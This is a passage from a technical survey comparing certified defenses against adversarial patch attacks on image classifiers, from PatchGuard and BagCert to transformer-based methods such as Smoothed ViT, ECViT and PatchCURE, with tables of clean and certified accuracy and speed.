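A column runs the full height of the image, so only the width of the patch matters. A tall, thin patch touches 4 columns, while a flat, wide one of the same area touches 27. Certifying against the wide patch would require a lead of more than 54 votes, but there are only 32 votes in total. Even for a patch 12 pixels wide and 2 pixels high, the columns have to be practically unanimous. Using rows instead would let an attacker choose a tall patch. BagCert uses square fields, so width and height matter equally, and even the most extreme patch shape affects only about a fifth of its positions.

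Metzen and Yatsura conclude that column smoothing and PatchGuard's masking of strips are not general defenses against patches, because an attacker need not use a square. The objection holds if a defender cannot rule out a long horizontal sticker. Most papers report the certified accuracy of strip-based defenses against squares, which is little evidence of their accuracy against flat patches. PatchGuard with BagNet-17 depends much less on shape. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet stayed between 11.7% and 15.3% across the nine shapes that Xiang and colleagues tested.

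BagCert also handled square patches of different sizes without retraining. The model with a 7-pixel field and a margin of 0.5 was close to the best BagCert configuration at every size Metzen and Yatsura tested. It could certify some images even against 10 by 10 patches, the largest size its training loss accounts for.

### Random crops and guarantees for several labels

Lin, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021) proposed another voting scheme in *Certified Robustness Against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Randomized Cropping*. Their defense takes random crops of the image, classifies each one and returns the class with the most votes. As in block smoothing, a patch can influence only the crops that overlap it.

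Because the crops are random, the number that overlap a patch varies between draws. In a 32 by 32 image, for example, a 5 by 5 patch near the centre overlaps 64 of the 841 possible 4 by 4 crops, or 7.6%. A draw of 100 crops contains about eight of these on average, but may contain four or twelve. A bound on the number of corrupted votes, and therefore the guarantee, holds only with a certain probability, unlike the guarantees of BagCert and de-randomized smoothing.

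Lin and colleagues report higher certified accuracy and faster classification than earlier defenses on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They found the method particularly effective against patches with realistic distortions, such as the rotation or scaling that occurs when a camera photographs a printed sticker.

Later work found that vote-based certificates were still looser than necessary. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) deals with classifiers that return their k highest-ranked labels, where k is now the number of labels. The usual proof compares the true class with each rival separately, each time assuming that the attacker gives all the votes they control to that one rival.

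Suppose the true class has 10 votes outside the patch, two rivals have 8 each, and the attacker controls 3 votes. If the proof considers each rival separately, each can reach 11, so it can't rule out both overtaking the true class. But if each position casts a single vote, the attacker would need 6 votes to lift both rivals to 11, so the true class is sure to stay in the top two. Checking every way of dividing the votes among many rivals would take too long. The paper's proposed method, CostCert, avoids this enumeration.

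## What the small receptive field cost in clean accuracy, 2020 to 2021

The defenses of 2020 and 2021 all made more mistakes on unpatched images than an undefended network did. Replacing a standard network with one that sees only small regions lowered accuracy, and so did the next step of clipping, masking or counting the local scores. Xiang and colleagues measured accuracy before and after each step, so their figures separate the two losses.

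### Where the accuracy went

On ImageNet, an undefended ResNet-50 classified 76.1% of images correctly. BagNet-17, which has a similar structure but receptive fields of 17 pixels, reached 56.5% without any defense. Robust masking with a window sized for a 2% patch lowered this to 54.6%. About nine tenths of the total loss of 21.5 percentage points came from the change of network. Clipping lowered accuracy more than masking did. Clipped BagNet reached 49.5%, 7 points below the undefended BagNet-17.

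The following table repeats the calculation for the two ten-class datasets, with a 2% patch on ImageNette and a 2.4% patch on CIFAR-10.

| | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy of ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 99.6% | 97.0% |
| Clean accuracy of undefended BagNet-17 | 56.5% | 95.9% | 85.4% |
| Points lost by changing the network | 19.6 | 3.7 | 11.6 |
| Further points lost by masking | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
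| Further points lost by masking, without masked training | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Further points lost by clipping instead | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

PatchGuard's masked training recovers part of the clean accuracy lost to masking. PatchGuard's figures without masked training are a fairer comparison with Clipped BagNet, which also uses a conventionally trained network. In that comparison, clipping reduced clean accuracy over three times as much as masking did on ImageNet, but less than masking did on the other two datasets.

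The shape of the clipping function may explain the difference. It turns logits of 20 and 30 into 0 and 0.46, but logits of 40 and 50 into 0.76 and 0.91, so a gap of 10 between high logits ends up about a third as large as the same gap between lower ones. With 1,000 classes, a similar class probably often scores almost as high as the right one at the same positions, and the classification then depends on the small differences between high scores that clipping shrinks.

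Some of the accuracy lost by switching to BagNet may come from its smaller size as well as its narrow view, because it replaces many 3 by 3 kernels with 1 by 1 kernels, which have one ninth as many weights. But de-randomized smoothing runs a full ResNet-50 on strips of the image and reached only 44.4% clean accuracy on ImageNet, so a narrow view can reduce accuracy substantially even when the network keeps all its weights.

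Xiang and colleagues describe PatchGuard's clean accuracy as high, which is true on ImageNette. In discussing limitations, they acknowledge that small receptive fields cause a "non-negligible" drop, which they expected better networks of this kind to reduce. Clean accuracy on ImageNet recovered sooner than that plan suggested. In August 2021, *PatchCleanser*, which works with any image classifier, reached almost 84%.

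### Ten classes and a thousand

Switching to BagNet with a 17-pixel receptive field lowered clean accuracy by 19.6 percentage points on ImageNet but only 3.7 on ImageNette. The field shows the same amount of detail in both datasets, because ImageNette consists of ImageNet photographs and BagNet takes 224 by 224 pixel images from both. The main difference between the datasets is the set of classes.

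ImageNette's ten classes have so little in common that a small square of the picture is often enough to identify the class. The only animals are a fish and a dog, and the other classes include a church, a golf ball and a chain saw. A patch of brown and white fur almost certainly belongs to the dog, an English springer. In the full ImageNet, the same fur could belong to a Welsh springer spaniel or to many other breeds, and telling them apart may require the shape of the head or the proportions of the body. A network that only adds up evidence from small squares can't relate distant parts of the image to one another.

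The class rankings support this explanation. BagNet-17 with robust masking ranked the right class first for 54.6% of clean ImageNet images, in the top two for 65.5% and in the top five for 76.6%. For 22% of images, then, the right class was in the top five of 1,000 but a wrong class ranked first. ImageNette lacks most of the classes that could outrank the right one in this way.

Percentage points also make the ImageNette loss look smaller than it is. ResNet-50 misclassified about 16 of the 3,925 validation images and BagNet-17 about 161. ResNet-50 made so few errors on ImageNette that this tenfold increase lowered accuracy by only a few points. On ImageNet, the error rate less than doubled, from 23.9% to 43.5%.

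Results were similar on two other small datasets. On photographs of cats and dogs, ResNet-50 reached 98.4% clean accuracy and BagNet with masking reached 97.5%, with 91.4% certified against a 2% patch. On a set with five kinds of flower, clean accuracy was 94.5% for ResNet-50 and 91.4% for BagNet with masking, which had a certified accuracy of 83.5%. The flower test used only about 730 images, so the 3.1-point loss is about 23 images.

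CIFAR-10 also has only ten classes, but changing the network lowered clean accuracy by 11.6 points. BagNet did poorly on its 32 by 32 pixel images, so Xiang's group enlarged them to 192 by 192, which makes each original pixel fill a 6 by 6 square. A 17 by 17 pixel receptive field covers 0.8% of the enlarged image, slightly more than the 0.6% it covers of an ImageNet photograph. But that area contains only about eight original pixels, compared with 289 in the ImageNet photograph. The enlargement blends in some colour from neighbouring pixels but adds no detail.

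ResNet-50 scored 97.0% on the same enlarged images, so the enlargement does not explain BagNet-17's lower accuracy. The images contain the information needed to classify them, but it is spread over distances larger than BagNet-17's receptive field. Xiang and colleagues remark that a person could not recognise most such small regions of a CIFAR-10 image either.

### Five defenses compared

PatchGuard's main comparison covers its two masked models and the three earlier certified defenses. Each cell lists clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

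| Defense | ImageNet, 2% patch | ImageNette, 2% patch | CIFAR-10, 2.4% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | not feasible | not feasible | 47.8% / 30.8% |
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% / 7.1% | 94.9% / 60.9% | 84.2% / 9.3% |
| De-randomized smoothing | 44.4% / 14.0% | 92.1% / 79.1% | 83.9% / 56.2% |
| Strips with robust masking | 43.6% / 15.7% | 92.1% / 79.9% | 84.6% / 57.7% |
| BagNet-17 with robust masking | 54.6% / 26.0% | 95.0% / 86.7% | 83.9% / 47.3% |

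The figures for Clipped BagNet and de-randomized smoothing come from PatchGuard's reruns, which used the settings the original papers found best. The rerun figures for de-randomized smoothing differ slightly from those Levine and Feizi reported. On CIFAR-10, using their certified accuracy of 57.6% reduces the masked strip model's lead over de-randomized smoothing from 1.5 points to 0.1.

Chiang and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 30.3% for interval bounds, rather than 30.8%. McCoyd, Park and colleagues repeat the lower figure in *Minority Reports Defense* (2020), as do Metzen and Yatsura. The higher figure may come from a rerun or a misprint, and it doesn't affect the ranking.

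BagNet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 strictly holds only against an attacker who changes the image after it is enlarged. Xiang's group enlarged the patch in proportion to the image, so the proof for a 5 by 5 patch assumes a patch of 30 by 30 pixels. They used bicubic interpolation, which computes each new pixel from a 4 by 4 block of original pixels, so changes made before the enlargement can spread beyond the 30 by 30 square.

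Interval bounds had by far the lowest clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, although they don't restrict the network's receptive field. The networks have to keep the calculated ranges narrow, and the range they must cover grows with the patch. Against a 2 by 2 patch, the method reached 65.8% clean and 51.9% certified accuracy. In Clipped BagNet and de-randomized smoothing, patch size affects only the proof, so clean accuracy is the same for every patch.

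Robust masking lies between these cases because a larger patch requires a larger mask. When the patch grew from 1% to 3% of the image, clean accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 55.1% to 54.1%, while certified accuracy fell from 32.3% to 19.7%. Clipped BagNet's certified accuracy fell from 13.4% to 3.1% for the same patch sizes.

BagNet with masking had the best results on both sets of large photographs. Strips had higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, probably because they show more detail. A strip four pixels wide contains 128 original pixels, about 16 times as many as a BagNet-17 field covers. The best type of network depended on the images, so a defender in 2021 could not choose one from ImageNet results alone.

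On ImageNet, the gap between the defense's clean and certified accuracy was larger than its loss of clean accuracy. ResNet-50 classified 76.1% of images correctly and BagNet with masking classified 54.6%, a loss of 21.5 percentage points. The proof covered only 26.0% of images, so the defense classified another 28.6% correctly without a guarantee.

Unlike the small-field models, *Minority Reports Defense* gives its network the whole image except for a mask, which it moves over all positions. On CIFAR-10 it reached 92.4% clean accuracy, well above the small-field models, with a network type that can reach 94.0% undefended. Its guarantee is weaker, however. For 43.8% of images, a 5 by 5 patch is guaranteed either to leave the prediction correct or to trigger an alarm. Xiang and colleagues cite another setting, with 90.6% clean and 62.1% certified accuracy, but consider the method too slow for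 large images.

### Wider and narrower fields

Like a wider column in de-randomized smoothing, a wider receptive field raises clean accuracy but increases k, which makes the proof harder. Xiang's group tested robust masking with BagNet-33, BagNet-17 and BagNet-9 to find the best balance. The shares in the table are calculated from the window formula.

| | BagNet-33 | BagNet-17 | BagNet-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
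| **ImageNette, 2% patch** | | | |
| Share of features affected | 11.1% | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| Clean accuracy | 96.3% | 95.0% | 91.8% |
| Certified accuracy | 86.0% | 86.7% | 82.8% |
| **CIFAR-10, 6.2% patch** | | | |
| Share of features affected | 25.0% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Clean accuracy | 87.9% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Certified accuracy | 20.6% | 26.8% | 37.5% |

On ImageNette, the 17-pixel field gave the highest certified accuracy for all three patch sizes, though its lead over the 33-pixel field was small. The two scored 89.0% and 88.9% against a 1% patch, a difference of about four images, and 83.0% and 82.1% against a 3% patch. The 33-pixel model, BagNet-33, had higher clean accuracy each time, by 1.3 to 1.5 points, so a user who expects few attacks could reasonably prefer it.

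BagNet-9 had lower clean and certified accuracy than BagNet-17. Against a 2% patch, the gap between clean and certified accuracy narrowed from 10.3 points with a 33-pixel receptive field to 8.3 with a 17-pixel field, then widened to 9.0 with a 9-pixel field. A smaller field should narrow the gap because the patch reaches fewer features, but at 9 pixels the remaining features probably also give the correct class a smaller lead.

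The 6.2% patch on CIFAR-10 measures 8 by 8 pixels before enlargement, and BagNet-9, which has the smallest receptive field, did best against it. PatchGuard's proof has to hold after the true class loses two windows of evidence. With BagNet-33, each window covers a quarter of the feature map, so the prediction may have to rest on half of the features. With BagNet-9, the two windows together cover less than a fifth of the map. PatchGuard therefore certified half of the images that BagNet-9 classified correctly, but less than a quarter of those that BagNet-33 did.

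The receptive field size that gave the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 depended on the size of the patch. Against a 2 by 2 patch, BagNet-17 was best with 63.8%, compared with 62.4% for BagNet-9 and 61.0% for BagNet-33. Against a 5 by 5 patch, BagNet-9 was best with 51.7%, followed by BagNet-17 with 47.3% and BagNet-33 with 42.7%. Patch size matters more for wide receptive fields because a large patch and a wide field together affect much of the feature map.

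These gains came with a large loss of clean accuracy. BagNet-9 misclassified a quarter of unpatched CIFAR-10 images, compared with 3% for ResNet-50. Few users would accept that loss, because most systems process far more ordinary images than attacked ones. The small receptive field does not alone explain the low accuracy, since BagCert reached 86% with a 7-pixel field on images of the original size.

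The accuracy lost to masking also depends on the receptive field, because wider fields need larger masks. On CIFAR-10 with the 6.2% patch, masking lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 points for BagNet-33, 2.1 for BagNet-17 and 1.4 for BagNet-9. Before masking, these networks were already 5.7, 11.6 and 20.6 points less accurate than ResNet-50, respectively, so widening the field saved much more accuracy than the larger mask removed.

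### Few correct positions with large scores

Clipping the logits had lowered accuracy on ImageNette most for networks with the smallest receptive fields. To see why, suppose a feature map has 100 positions and the image shows a dog. A network with small fields recognises the dog at only 20 positions and gives "dog" a score of 40 at each. At the other 80 it detects nothing distinctive and gives "cat" a score of 5. Dog wins 800 to 400. If the defender clips every score at 5, cat wins 400 to 100.

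A network with wider receptive fields might recognise the dog at 70 positions with a score of 10 and give "cat" a score of 5 at the other 30. "Dog" wins by 700 to 150, and still wins by 350 to 150 after the same cut. This network doesn't need large scores because most of its positions favour the right class.

Xiang and colleagues repeated the clipping test on CIFAR-10, where small regions contain less detail.

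| Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 | No limits | Logits cut to 0–50 | Logits cut to 0–15 | Logits cut to 0–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 97.0% | 97.0% | 96.7% | 93.9% |
| BagNet-33 | 91.3% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 84.7% |
| BagNet-17 | 85.4% | 83.2% | 73.3% | 64.5% |
| BagNet-9 | 76.4% | 75.1% | 66.3% | 57.1% |

The tightest limit lowered clean accuracy by about 3 points for ResNet-50 and about 7 for BagNet-33, but by around 20 for each of the two smaller networks. On ImageNette, BagNet-17's accuracy fell by only 8 points under the same limit. Low resolution and small receptive fields have the same effect here, since both leave fewer positions at which the network can recognise the object.

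Replacing the logits with votes discards how strongly each region supports a class. When Xiang's group did this in the masked BagNet-17, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 83.9% to 66.5%, about twice the drop on ImageNette. This result applies to networks trained on averaged logits. BagCert trains its network for voting, which probably explains much of its higher accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### Predictions with part of the map missing

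How much masking lowers clean accuracy also depends on how well the network classifies images when features are missing. Xiang's group ran their sliding-window deletion test on the undefended BagNet-17 with several window sizes.

| Size of deleted window | None | 2×2 | 4×4 | 6×6 | 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, average accuracy | 95.9% | 95.9% | 95.9% | 95.8% | 95.7% |
| ImageNette, images with an error for at least one window | 4.1% | 5.1% | 6.1% | 7.3% | 8.5% |
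| CIFAR-10, average accuracy | 85.4% | 85.3% | 85.1% | 84.7% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR-10, images with an error for at least one window | 14.6% | 18.8% | 22.6% | 27.0% | 29.0% |

Average accuracy hardly changes because most windows contain little that affects the prediction. On ImageNette, removing a 6 by 6 window changed the prediction at only 0.4% of positions, or about two of the 441 possible per image. On CIFAR-10 the share was 2.1%, or about six of 289. CIFAR-10 also has a smaller feature map, 22 by 22, so the same window removes a larger part of it.

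Robust masking always deletes the strongest window for each class rather than an average one, and for the true class that window is likely to lie on the object. This helps explain why clean accuracy on ImageNette fell to 95.0% under the full defense, compared with an average of 95.8% in the deletion test.

A certificate has to hold for the worst position of the patch, so one harmful window among hundreds can prevent a proof even though it barely affects the average over all windows. Certified accuracy therefore fell much faster than clean accuracy as windows grew, especially on CIFAR-10, where the number of images with at least one harmful 6 by 6 window was nearly twice the number misclassified without a mask.

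### Inference time

Some of the defenses also slowed classification. Xiang and colleagues measured how long each model took to classify one ImageNette image on a single Tesla P100 graphics processor.

| Model | Time per image |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 11.8 ms |
| BagNet-17 | 12.1 ms |
| BagNet-17 with robust masking | 16.6 ms |
| Strips, as in de-randomized smoothing | 387.9 ms |
| Strips with robust masking | 404.4 ms |

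BagNet with masking took about 40% longer than ResNet-50, and nearly all of the difference came from the masking step. That step handles each class separately, so it may take longer with ImageNet's 1,000 classes than with these ten. At the measured speed, the defense could process about 60 images per second, enough for a camera that records 30 frames per second. The strip-based model processed fewer than three images per second. For each image, it classifies 299 strips of 25 by 299 pixels, which together contain about 45 times as many pixels as one image of 224 by 224.

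BagNet-17 and ResNet-50 run at nearly the same speed only when the processor handles one image at a time. Brendel and Bethge found that ResNet-50 was 3.7 times as fast as the BagNets on batches of 64 images. A single image probably leaves much of a graphics processor idle, so BagNet's extra computation adds little time. The defense would add little delay in a car that has to react to each frame immediately, but a service that classifies millions of stored photographs would need several times as much computing power.

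## 2021 to 2026: transformers, wide-view defenses and hybrid models

From 2021 on, researchers recovered most of the clean accuracy lost to small receptive fields. Some kept the strips of de-randomized smoothing but classified them with a transformer instead of a convolutional network. PatchCleanser applied the classifier to the whole image and hid parts of it with masks. PatchCURE later combined the two approaches in a single network, with small receptive fields in its early layers and a full view of the image in its later ones.

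### Why transformers suit strips

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square tiles, usually 16 by 16 pixels. It turns each tile into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the tile's position. Self-attention, the network's main operation, computes a weighted average over all the tokens for each token, with weights that depend on the tokens' contents. Fully connected layers then process each token separately, and a final layer computes the class scores.

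Self-attention works on any number of tokens, so a transformer still runs if some are missing. Salman, Jain and colleagues at MIT used this property in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*. Their defense, Smoothed ViT, is de-randomized smoothing with a transformer as the base classifier. For each strip, it encodes all tiles with their positions, drops tokens whose tiles are completely hidden, and passes the rest through the attention layers. The remaining tokens keep their position information, and dropping the others hardly changes accuracy.

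A convolutional network can't skip the hidden area in this way. Its kernels slide over a complete grid and need a value at every position, so the defender has to fill the hidden area with blanks, which the network then has to process. The network's receptive field also grows only layer by layer, whereas each visible token in a transformer can use information from all the others from the first layer.

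An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 14 by 14 tiles, or 196 tokens. A strip 19 pixels wide touches two columns of tiles at most positions and three at the others, which leaves 28 or 42 tokens. With 28 tokens, the fully connected layers need one seventh of their usual computation and attention needs one forty-ninth, because attention's computation grows with the square of the number of tokens. The fully connected layers account for most of the computation when there are so few tokens, so the time per strip grows roughly in proportion to the strip's width.

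Salman and colleagues compared the speed of similarly sized networks on strips of this width. The small transformer, ViT-S, was 10.7 times as fast as ResNet-50, and the larger ViT-B was 22 times as fast as a wide 101-layer ResNet. ViT-B was also slightly faster than ResNet-18, which has about one eighth as many weights.

### Strip width and stride

The transformer does not change how many votes a patch can affect or the lead needed for a certificate. With one 19-pixel strip per pixel column, a 32-pixel patch can affect 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of the 224 votes, so a certificate requires a lead of more than 100 votes. With 37-pixel strips, the patch can affect 68 votes and the required lead rises to more than 136, or 61% of all votes.

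On ImageNet, Salman's group trained ViT-B on 19-pixel strips and then used 37-pixel strips at test time. Clean accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.2%, while certified accuracy against a 2% patch barely changed, from 38.3% to 38.2%. The wider strips evidently produced enough additional correct votes to meet the higher threshold. On CIFAR-10, the group found the same steep trade-off as Levine and Feizi.

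A stride greater than 1 reduces the number of strips. With a stride of 10, the defense computes 23 votes instead of 224. The window formula then gives k = ⌈50/10⌉ = 5, so the winning class must lead by more than 10 of the 23 votes, about the same proportion as before. This made ViT-B ten times faster, and its certified accuracy against a 2% patch fell only slightly, to 36.9%.

Rounding makes the loss in certified accuracy larger for smaller patches. A 1% patch is 23 pixels wide and can affect 41 votes at stride 1. At stride 10, 41/10 rounds up to 5, the same k as for the 2% patch. Certified accuracy against the 1% patch therefore fell from 43.8% to 36.9%.

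The formula also assumes that the strips are evenly spaced. If they start at pixels 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 220, the last start is only four pixels from the first, counting around the edge of the image. If the strips wrap around that edge, as they do at stride 1, a 32-pixel patch at the left border touches six strips rather than five. The certificate would then need the threshold for k = 6. The formula gives this value of k for a 3% patch, for which the reported certified accuracy is 31.4%.

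### Smoothed ViT on ImageNet

Salman's group reported the following results, taking most of the figures for earlier defenses from the original papers or from PatchGuard. The times are for classifying 1,024 images.

| Model | Seconds | Clean | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-50 | 0.67 | 76.1% | – | – | – |
| Undefended ViT-B | 0.95 | 81.8% | – | – | – |
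| Clipped BagNet | 3.05 | 49.5% | 13.4% | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| PatchGuard, best model for each size | 3.05 | 55.1% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% |
| BagCert | 8.60 | 45.3% | – | 22.9% | – |
| De-randomized smoothing, earlier figures | 149.5 | 44.4% | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% |
| Strips of 19 pixels, ResNet-50 retrained | 149.5 | 51.5% | 22.8% | 18.3% | 15.3% |
| Strips of 19 pixels, wide ResNet-101 | 694.5 | 61.4% | 33.3% | 28.1% | 24.1% |
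| Strips of 19 pixels, ViT-S | 14.0 | 63.5% | 36.8% | 31.6% | 27.9% |
| Strips of 19 pixels, ViT-B | 31.5 | 69.3% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% |
| Strips of 37 pixels, ViT-B | 58.7 | 73.2% | 43.0% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| Strips of 19 pixels, stride 10, ViT-B | 3.2 | 68.3% | 36.9% | 36.9% | 31.4% |

Part of the improvement over the earlier figures for de-randomized smoothing came from better training, not from transformers. The MIT researchers found that stopping the ResNet's training at the right moment raised its certified accuracy from 14.0% to 18.3%. ViT-S exceeded this better-trained ResNet-50 by 12.0 percentage points in clean accuracy and 13.3 points in certified accuracy. ViT-B exceeded the wide ResNet by 7.9 and 10.2 points, respectively.

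The defense lowers the clean accuracy of Salman and colleagues' most accurate model by 8.6 points, from the 81.8% that the same transformer reaches without it. Salman and colleagues point out that the model is only 3 points below an undefended ResNet-50, but ResNet-50 is less accurate than the undefended transformer. The 8.6-point drop is still far smaller than the 21.5 points that PatchGuard lost relative to ResNet-50.

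Strips are still weak when the part that identifies an object fills only a small area, because most strips miss it and vote without useful evidence. Column voting also remains weak against wide, flat patches. With 19-pixel strips, no image can be certified against a patch 94 pixels wide, even if the patch is only one pixel high.

### ECViT and ViP

*Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) also uses a transformer to classify strips. Its defense, ECViT, changes how the network is trained and how it processes the strips.

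During training, the network has to reconstruct hidden parts of the picture as well as classify it. A narrow strip contains too little information to reconstruct the whole image, so Chen's group divided the task into stages:

1. The network sees about 60% of the image and reconstructs all of it.
2. It sees a strip covering 30% and reconstructs the 60% around it.
3. It sees only a strip of the final width and reconstructs the 30% around it.

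The network predicts tokens rather than pixels, and a second, pretrained network supplies the target tokens. This is meant to teach the classifier how a small part of an object relates to its surroundings, which are missing from its input when it votes.

ECViT speeds up classification by dividing the image into adjacent strips and letting tokens attend only to others in the same strip, so one pass produces a separate vote for each strip. The defense then shifts the strips by one pixel and repeats until it has covered every position. With 37-pixel strips, this takes 37 passes instead of 224.

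On ImageNet, ECViT with ViT-B and 37-pixel strips reached 78.6% clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy was 47.4%, 41.7% and 37.3% against patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the image. Its clean accuracy was 5.4 points higher than that of Smoothed ViT at the same strip width, and its certified accuracy against 2% patches was 3.5 points higher.

It is harder to tell how much of this gain comes from the reconstruction task. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the task raised the clean accuracy of ViT-S from 80.4% to 87.6%. But Salman's group reached 88.4% with ViT-S on strips without reconstruction, so the plain model in Chen's comparison was probably undertrained. For ViT-B, the task improved clean accuracy by 2.2 points and certified accuracy by 5.6 points.

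The CIFAR-10 tables in both papers also compare results for different patch sizes. They list certified accuracies of 56.2% for de-randomized smoothing and 57.7% for PatchGuard under 4 by 4 patches, but the PatchGuard paper reported both figures for 5 by 5 patches, so the tables probably overstate the transformers' lead.

Li, Zhang and Xie's ViP (2022) has separate modes for detecting an attack and for recovering the right label. The recovery mode takes a vote over a transformer's predictions on partial views, as Smoothed ViT and ECViT do. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists ViP with 75.8% clean and 40.4% certified accuracy against a 2% patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) quotes 70.8% and 41.4% from the original ViP paper, probably for a different setting. By either figure, ViP's certified accuracy was two or three points higher than Smoothed ViT's and no higher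 than ECViT's.

These strip-voting defenses are all still slow at their most robust settings. On the GPU that Xiang's group used for PatchCURE, ECViT classified 2.25 images per second and ViP and Smoothed ViT each classified 0.8, compared with 192 for an undefended ViT-B.

### PatchCleanser and the return of the full view

In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal argue that a small receptive field limits the damage from a patch but also limits the information in each feature. They note that earlier certified defenses had at best about 55% clean accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 80 to 90% for undefended models, and that certified accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Their defense therefore runs an ordinary classifier on copies of the whole image, each with a mask in a different position. The positions are chosen so that at least one mask covers the patch completely. If the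 predictions disagree, the defense adds a second mask to decide which label to trust. PatchCleanser reached 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 62.1% certified accuracy against a 2% patch, more than twice PatchGuard's certified accuracy. It is slow because the complete network must run on every masked copy. In PatchCURE's tests, which used no additional training data, PatchCleanser reached 82.5% clean and 61.1% certified accuracy but classified only 2.1 images per second, about one ninetieth of an undefended ViT-B's speed. A faster setting classified 12.5 images per second with 55.1% certified accuracy.

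### PatchCURE: a narrow view first, then a full one

PatchCleanser masks pixels, so it has to run the whole network again for each mask. If a defender could mask features inside the network instead, the layers before the mask would run only once. But in an ordinary transformer, every token attends to every other token in the first attention layer, so a patch that covers one tile can alter all 196 tokens. Only a mask over the whole grid would then remove its effect.

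PatchCURE, which Xiang's group published at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2024, divides an existing network at a chosen layer. The layers before the split are given a small receptive field, so a patch can corrupt only one block of the features they extract. The layers after the split keep their full receptive field and classify the features several times, with different parts masked each time.

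For the early part of the model, Xiang and colleagues modified the transformer to use local attention. They divided the tokens into fixed groups and let each token attend only within its group. A corrupted token can then affect only its own group, even after many such layers. The table below shows the three groupings they tested with ViT-B. The counts of affected tokens come from the window formula, using the group width as both field size and stride.

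| Tokens in a group | Receptive field | Tokens a 32-pixel patch can affect, of 196 | Clean accuracy without a defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 32×32 pixels | 16 | 72.7% |
| 14×1 | 224×16 pixels | 42 | 77.4% |
| 14×2 | 224×32 pixels | 56 | 79.4% |
| All 14×14 | whole image | 196 | 83.7% |

For example, groups of 14 by 2 tokens are full-height strips 32 pixels wide. A 32-pixel patch can overlap two neighbouring strips, which together contain 56 tokens. Local attention runs at about the same speed as ordinary attention because having fewer token pairs offsets the time spent rearranging tokens into groups.

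The operation that joins the two parts is PatchCleanser's double-masking, applied to features instead of pixels. To check whether a correctly labelled test image gets a certificate, the defender follows these steps:

1. Run the narrow layers once on the clean image.
2. Use the window formula to find every block of features that a patch could corrupt.
3. Choose a set of masks so that at least one of them covers each block completely.
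4. Run the remaining layers with every pair of masks, and certify the image if all the predictions are correct.

Double-masking can certify predictions from features as well as pixels because its proof requires only that the corruption lie inside one block that some mask covers. The values inside that block can be anything, including the outputs of an earlier layer. The small receptive fields of the earlier layers guarantee that an allowed patch, whatever it contains, corrupts features only within such a block. An image that passes the test on its features is therefore safe from every allowed patch in pixel space.

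During training, the researchers masked random parts of the feature map at the layer where they planned to split the network. This prepares the later layers for the gaps they will encounter.

### Where to divide the network

ViT-B has twelve attention layers, and the defender can make any number of them narrow, from none to all twelve. If all twelve are narrow, only averaging and a linear classifier come after the mask, and repeating these steps takes little computation. If none are narrow, PatchCURE masks the input and becomes PatchCleanser. The table shows results on ImageNet for one patch covering 2% of the image, measured on an RTX A4000 graphics processor.

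| Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ViT-B | 83.7% | – | 191.7 |
| PatchCURE, 14×2 groups, 12 narrow layers | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, 14×1 groups, 12 narrow layers | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182.0 |
| PatchCURE, 2×2 groups, 12 narrow layers | 71.3% | 46.8% | 158.1 |
| PatchCURE, 14×2 groups, 9 narrow layers | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
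| PatchCURE, 14×2 groups, 6 narrow layers | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| PatchCURE, 14×2 setting, no narrow layers | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 |
| PatchCURE, 14×1 setting, no narrow layers | 82.5% | 53.8% | 8.3 |
| PatchCURE, 2×2 setting, no narrow layers | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust setting | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| ECViT | 78.6% | 41.7% | 2.25 |
| PatchGuard, BagNet-17 | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |

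The fastest version of PatchCURE runs almost as fast as the undefended network. It is about 84 times as fast as ECViT, with similar clean accuracy and certified accuracy 2.5 points higher. The comparison shows that much of the strip voters' running time came from processing overlapping strips one after another. PatchCURE's groups do not overlap, and it processes them all in one pass.

Giving the later layers a full view of the image quickly recovers clean accuracy. With six narrow and six wide layers, the network is only 1.9 points less accurate than the undefended ViT-B. Making the other six layers wide adds 0.4 points of accuracy but reduces speed by over 40%. A defender who wants clean accuracy therefore has little reason to use fewer than six narrow layers in this configuration.

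Certified accuracy changes less with the position of the split. In the 14×2 setting, it rises only from 44.2% with twelve narrow layers to 47.8% with none. Changing to the 2×2 setting raises it further, to 61.6%, probably because of the shape of the masks. A mask sized for full-height strips hides a large part of the picture, and the certificate has to hold with two of them in place. Small square masks hide less, but the defender needs many more to cover all positions, which would explain why the 2×2 version classifies only two images per second.

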